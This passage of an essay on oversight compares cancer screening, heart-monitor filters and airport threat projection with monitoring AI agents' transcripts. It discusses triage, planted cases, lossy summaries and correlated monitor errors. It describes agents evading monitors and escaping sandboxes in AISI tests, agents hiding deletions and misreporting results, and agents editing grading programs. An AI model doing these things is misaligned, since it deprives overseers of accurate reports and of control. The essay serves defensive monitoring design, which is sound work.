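Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no extra false alarms. If they had only become readier to recall women, the false-alarm rate would have risen too. Their d′, the measure in signal detection theory of how well they distinguish women with cancer from those without, rose from about 2.8 to 3.0.

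Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have done harm. An AI monitor could likewise improve its hit rate by finding more minor misbehaviour without preventing any more serious incidents.

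Radiologists could also see the risk scores. The researchers hoped this would use the prevalence effect to advantage, by making radiologists readier to recall women with high scores and more cautious about recalling the others. But radiologists didn't simply follow the software. They were told to recall anyone in roughly the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously false, and they recalled only 39% of that group. Because the trial tested the sorting, scores and marks together, it can't show which helped most.

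### An alert after the reader has decided

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each scan and could choose whether to use a viewer with AI support. The software tagged 57% of scans as normal. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5%, but radiologists first read these without further help. If a radiologist dismissed one, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

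At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 of the women. The table shows what happened to the most suspicious scans in that group.

| Step | Scans |
|---|---|
| The software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist dismissed it and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman had further tests | 541 |
| The tests confirmed cancer | 204 |

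One alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and these 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some. The researchers don't yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also right.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when using AI. This is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial because radiologists decided when to use the software. Some used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged normal and then switched to another program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The adjustment was meant to correct for this. Vara, which makes the software, also took part in the study.

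The "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans with this tag, or 1.3 per 10,000. When neither radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164 such scans, or 2.3 per 10,000. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 45 cancers in total, or to which radiologists read which scans. But it is also what we would expect if the tag made radiologists look less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on scans with no tag and 99 seconds on the most suspicious ones.

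A company could use the same order as this study, with reviewers judging a transcript first and seeing the monitor's verdict only if it disagreed with theirs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly recommends that people record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement. Reviewing in this order only works for transcripts that a person was going to read anyway, which are a tiny share of an AI company's traffic.

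### A filter for heart recordings

Some patients have a small heart monitor under the skin that sends a recording to their clinic whenever it detects an abnormal rhythm. Many of these detections are false. Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Implantable cardiac monitors*, applied a filter that rejected 43% of 61,517 recordings from 368 patients. The researchers also timed nine reviewers in five hospitals, who reviewed an average of 105 recordings an hour. At that speed, reviewing the recordings from 100 patients takes 23 minutes a day. Skipping the rejected recordings would cut this to 13 minutes.

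The saving is a calculation, because nobody in the study worked with the filter. To estimate what the filter would miss, a panel of doctors judged a sample of 2,000 recordings and found 708 real abnormal rhythms. The filter had rejected 15 of these, or 2.6% after adjusting for how common each type of rhythm was. For 13 of the 15 patients, it had let through another abnormal recording, usually of the same kind and at most three days later, so the mistake might not have delayed their diagnosis for long. An AI agent may leak a password only once, in which case a filter that missed the leak would have no later one to catch.

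This filter's task was also easier than that of an AI company's monitors. It removed less than half of the recordings, and about a third of those in the doctors' sample were real. A company with a million transcripts a day has to remove 99.99% of them to leave 100 for its reviewers.

### Why screening is easier than monitoring AI

The results of cancer screening can be checked reliably. Pathologists examine tissue from women whose scans look suspicious, and a cancer registry eventually records most of the cancers that screening missed. An AI company has no comparable record of deception that went undetected. It may find out about a deleted database, but it may never learn that a model gave a user a false account of its work.

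Tumours also look much the same from year to year. Vara could train its software on more than two million mammograms and expect next year's scans to resemble them. AI companies replace their models every few months, and newer models reveal less in their reasoning traces than older ones. A monitor that catches 95% of one model's misbehaviour may catch much less of its successor's.

AI monitoring also differs from cancer screening because an agent could try to avoid detection. A tumour won't change its appearance because one radiologist reads low-risk scans and two read the rest, but an agent that knew how a company sorted its transcripts could try to look routine. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, some agents told to escape from a sandbox already got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

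Rarity makes the problem worse. About 8 in every 1,000 women in the AI group of the Swedish trial had a cancer that screening found or that appeared later. Bad transcripts are about 800 times rarer in the example of a company with 10 in a million. The screening trials show that people can find rare targets better with software than alone, but not that this holds when targets are so much rarer or when an agent is trying to hide.

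### Planted threats at airports

Like AI companies, airports have few known answers to check their screeners against, because real bombs are so rare that a screener could stop paying attention for years without anyone noticing. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The system tells screeners when they have caught a planted threat and records the share they catch. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if that share falls below a minimum.

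The recorded hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect threats. At the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of planted threats. But when 51 screeners examined 600 of the images, they rated 34% as unrealistic. Some objects appeared to pass through others, and some were in implausible places, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those added to bags. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who catch more planted threats also do better in certification tests.

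Planted cases can improve performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and showed the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Their false-alarm rate stayed below about 2%. In a later version with two possible targets, the hit rate rose from 69% to 74%.

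The improvement depended on what the researchers planted. When people searched for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a related experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen planted most often, which may explain the difference. Planting a target helped people find it even without feedback, so planted cases seem to work mainly by making a target feel more common. If a company planted only examples of agents editing their grading programs, its reviewers might get better at spotting those edits but not at noticing omissions.

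It is less clear whether planting test threats raises detection at real airports. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection improved at airports that had adopted the practice compared with those that hadn't, but the two groups may also differ in training or staff. Screeners said the planted threats made the work more engaging.

Planted signals also let researchers measure attention during real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* identifies only four studies that tested whether vigilance declines on the job. In one, researchers mixed simulated data into live air traffic on the screens of 16 radar operators and found no decline. An older study of radar operators found a decline after 30 minutes in those looking for submarines and after 45 minutes in those looking for aircraft. Results can therefore differ even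 among trained people doing similar work, so a company would have to test its own reviewers to learn whether they get worse during a shift.

### Planting errors in an agent's work

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls planted errors "canaries" and suggests that someone who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. It also proposes giving agents impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether they admit they can't do them. These are proposals, but Anthropic's experiment shows that planted test cases can measure how often people miss dangerous actions. Testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands hidden among permission requests.

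Measuring reviewers accurately takes time. If a reviewer catches 70% of 80 planted cases, the true rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. At one planted case per working day, reaching 80 would take about four months. Improving detection may take many more planted cases than measuring it, since planted displays made up between a sixth and a quarter of all displays in the letter experiments. Even at a sixth, a team would add one planted case for every five ordinary ones, increasing its work by a fifth.

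Realism is likely to be a problem here too. A transcript written as a test may read differently from an agent's normal work, and reviewers would learn to recognise the style. Adapting real incidents should help, as would occasionally asking reviewers to guess which cases were planted. If they can tell, their hit rate on planted cases is weak evidence of how often they would catch real ones.

Reviewers also need to trust the purpose of the tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that monitoring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve their scores. A reviewer who could lose their job for missing a planted case has good reason to flag everything that looks slightly odd. The company should therefore count false alarms as well as hits.

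### What summaries lose

Summaries also reduce reading, and they leave the person to decide what matters. But with a million transcripts a day, even 20-word summaries that take five seconds each would require 1,400 hours of reading a day. That is nearly as long as reviewing every alert from the single monitor in the earlier example.

In 2025, Anthropic described a system called hierarchical summarisation for monitoring AI models that operate computers. A model summarises each interaction, and the system then summarises those summaries to give an overview of how people are using the product. This can reveal harm that no single interaction would show. For instance, thousands of clicks on an advertisement from the same customer may be fraud, even though one click would not seem suspicious.

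The same method is much worse at preserving a single odd event. If one 20-word summary covers 100 runs, the reading time falls from 1,400 hours to 14, but the summary has an average of only a fifth of a word per run. Details can also be lost at each level of summary. If each level has a 90% chance of keeping an important detail, the detail has a 73% chance of surviving three levels. At 80% per level, that chance is 51%.

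Summaries are most likely to omit details that look harmless on their own. For example, an agent might delete a failed experiment and later report the average of those that remain. A summary of the early steps might say that the agent tidied up its files, and a summary of the later steps might say that it reported its results. Only the next level of summary covers both events, and it is based on a summary that no longer mentions the deletion. To avoid this, the lower-level summaries could list every deletion, every failed check and every conflict between a tool's result and the agent's report, whether or not it looked suspicious at the time.

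Reviewers may not notice the loss, since Bhambri and colleagues' readers thought summaries had fewer gaps than the full traces. But people do catch some errors with well-designed summaries. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summary of a finished web task and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. Participants found the most errors with a summary built around the task's requirements, fewer with a version that had citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Twelve people are too few to settle the order, but the flowchart's poor result fits the researchers' other finding that people accept wrong answers because the process looks reasonable.

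Linking each claim to the passage it came from lets a reviewer check it in seconds. This should help when the passage contains the decisive evidence, since programmers in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues mostly recognised defects once they had the right evidence. But the links only help if people follow them, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

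Links also can't show what a summary left out. Both claims in the summary of the arithmetic run, "ran the code and gave the user the answer", could link to supporting passages, and the reviewer would still miss the discrepancy. A separate program could catch it by comparing the numbers in the tool results with those in the answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly recommends checking an agent's account of its work against the raw log of its actions.

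### Adding a second monitor

The monitor in the earlier example flagged about 10,000 transcripts a day, and fewer than 10 of them were real cases. Suppose the company adds a second monitor that examines each of those alerts more carefully. It sends the reviewers 90% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's. The reviewers catch 70% of the real cases they see and wrongly flag 3% of the harmless ones, as in the example at the start.

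| | Harmless transcripts | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| A day's traffic | 999,990 | 10 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 10,000 | 9.5 |
| Passed on by the second monitor | 100 | 8.6 |
| Flagged by reviewers | 3 | 6.0 |

People now receive about 109 cases a day. At ten minutes each, these take 18 hours, a little more than two people can review in a working day. Making the first monitor stricter gave a similar workload, but only 6.0 real cases reached people, who would catch 4.2 of them. The second monitor therefore raises the number caught by more than 40% without adding to the reviewers' work.

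Good triage can reduce the prevalence effect as well as the workload. About 8% of the cases reviewers see are real, compared with 0.1% before triage. By the formula for the best criterion, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.4 who weighs misses and false alarms equally catches 5% of real cases when one case in 1,000 is real and 61% when one in 10 is.

For live monitoring, the company needs more staff time than the 18 hours a day that the work takes. By the queueing formula used earlier, cases would wait an average of 31 minutes with one reviewer always on duty. With two, the average wait would fall below two minutes, but the company would pay for 48 hours of staff time a day to get 18 hours of work done.

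The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cases a day | Review hours | Real cases reaching people | Real cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 109 | 18 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| Second monitor passes on 10% of harmless alerts | 1,009 | 168 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| Second monitor passes on 30% of harmless alerts | 3,009 | 501 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| Second monitor passes on 60% of real cases | 106 | 18 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
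| Reviewers miss half of real cases | 109 | 18 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Only one transcript in a million is real | 101 | 17 | 0.9 of 1 | 0.6 of 1 |

### When monitors make the same mistakes

The least realistic assumption is that the monitors' mistakes are unrelated. A transcript that the first monitor wrongly flags is usually strange in some way, perhaps because the agent was testing a company's security or deleting old files, so the second monitor may well flag it too. Its false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary transcripts could easily rise to 10% or 30% on these, and the table shows that the company would then need 21 or 63 full-time reviewers instead of about two.

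Shared misses do less damage in this arrangement. Both monitors have to flag a case before a person sees it, so fewer cases are lost when the monitors miss the same ones. If the second monitor catches 90% of all real cases, and its misses include every case the first one misses, then 9.0 out of 10 real cases reach people instead of 8.6.

A monitor's overall detection rate can overstate how well it catches what another monitor has overlooked. For example, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the newer version of a mammogram-reading program gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, but only 44.5% of those that appeared between screenings. The first figure would therefore be a poor estimate of how many of the cancers that radiologists miss the software would catch.

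Part of that gap exists because some cancers weren't visible yet. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine earlier scans from 119 women whose cancers appeared between screenings. In 69% of cases, the radiologists could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Some misbehaviour may likewise leave no sign in a transcript, and adding more monitors that read the same transcript won't help then. A probe that reads activations might help, because it uses different evidence.

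Reviewers aren't independent of the monitors either. Sánchez reviews small studies in which people read scans much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. If the second monitor sends a case on with a plausible innocent explanation, the reviewer may accept it, and the 70% hit rate would then be too high for those cases. Showing the explanation only after the reviewer has decided would reduce this risk.

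The most serious failure would be a new kind of misbehaviour that neither monitor recognises. The hit rates in the example are averages over cases the company already knows about. If five of the day's ten real cases were of a new kind that both monitors always missed, reviewers would receive only 4.3 on average and catch about three. Their workload would hardly change, so they could not detect the problem from their queue.

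### Sampling what nobody flagged

Random checks of discarded transcripts are one way to look for such a blind spot. At the example company, about 990,000 transcripts a day never raise an alert, and they contain an average of 0.5 real cases. The second monitor clears another 9,900, which contain an average of 0.95. A cleared transcript is therefore about 190 times as likely to be a real case as one that never raised an alert, so it makes sense to check the cleared transcripts first.

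Even so, a full-time reviewer who read 48 cleared alerts a day would come across a real case only about once every 217 working days. If the reviewer instead read transcripts that never raised an alert, it would take about 165 years to come across one.

Finding no misbehaviour in a random sample still gives some information about how common it is. If more than about 3/n of all transcripts contained misbehaviour, a reviewer who read n of them at random would have at least a 95% chance of finding some. One person reads 12,000 transcripts in a year, so finding nothing in that time would suggest that fewer than one in 4,000 contains misbehaviour. That could still mean up to 250 cases a day, 25 times as many as the example assumes. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would require reading 300,000 transcripts, which is 25 years of work for one person. These figures assume that the reader never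 misses a case.

Software can read far larger samples, as it presumably does with the 5% of unflagged activity that OpenAI's system passes on. The software should use a different model or different evidence from the original monitor, or it may repeat its mistakes. A company can also sample more heavily where a missed case would do the most harm, such as among agents with access to payroll, or where the monitor's score fell just short of an alert. If the company checks one group at ten times the usual rate, it has to give each case found there a tenth of the usual weight when it estimates the total.

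Planted cases give faster results, but they test only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to plant, while a random sample could turn up a kind that nobody had imagined. If the company adds planted cases to the traffic before it reaches the first monitor, it can count how many reach a reviewer who recognises them. About 92 cases would be enough to measure a 60% hit rate for the whole system to within 10 percentage points.
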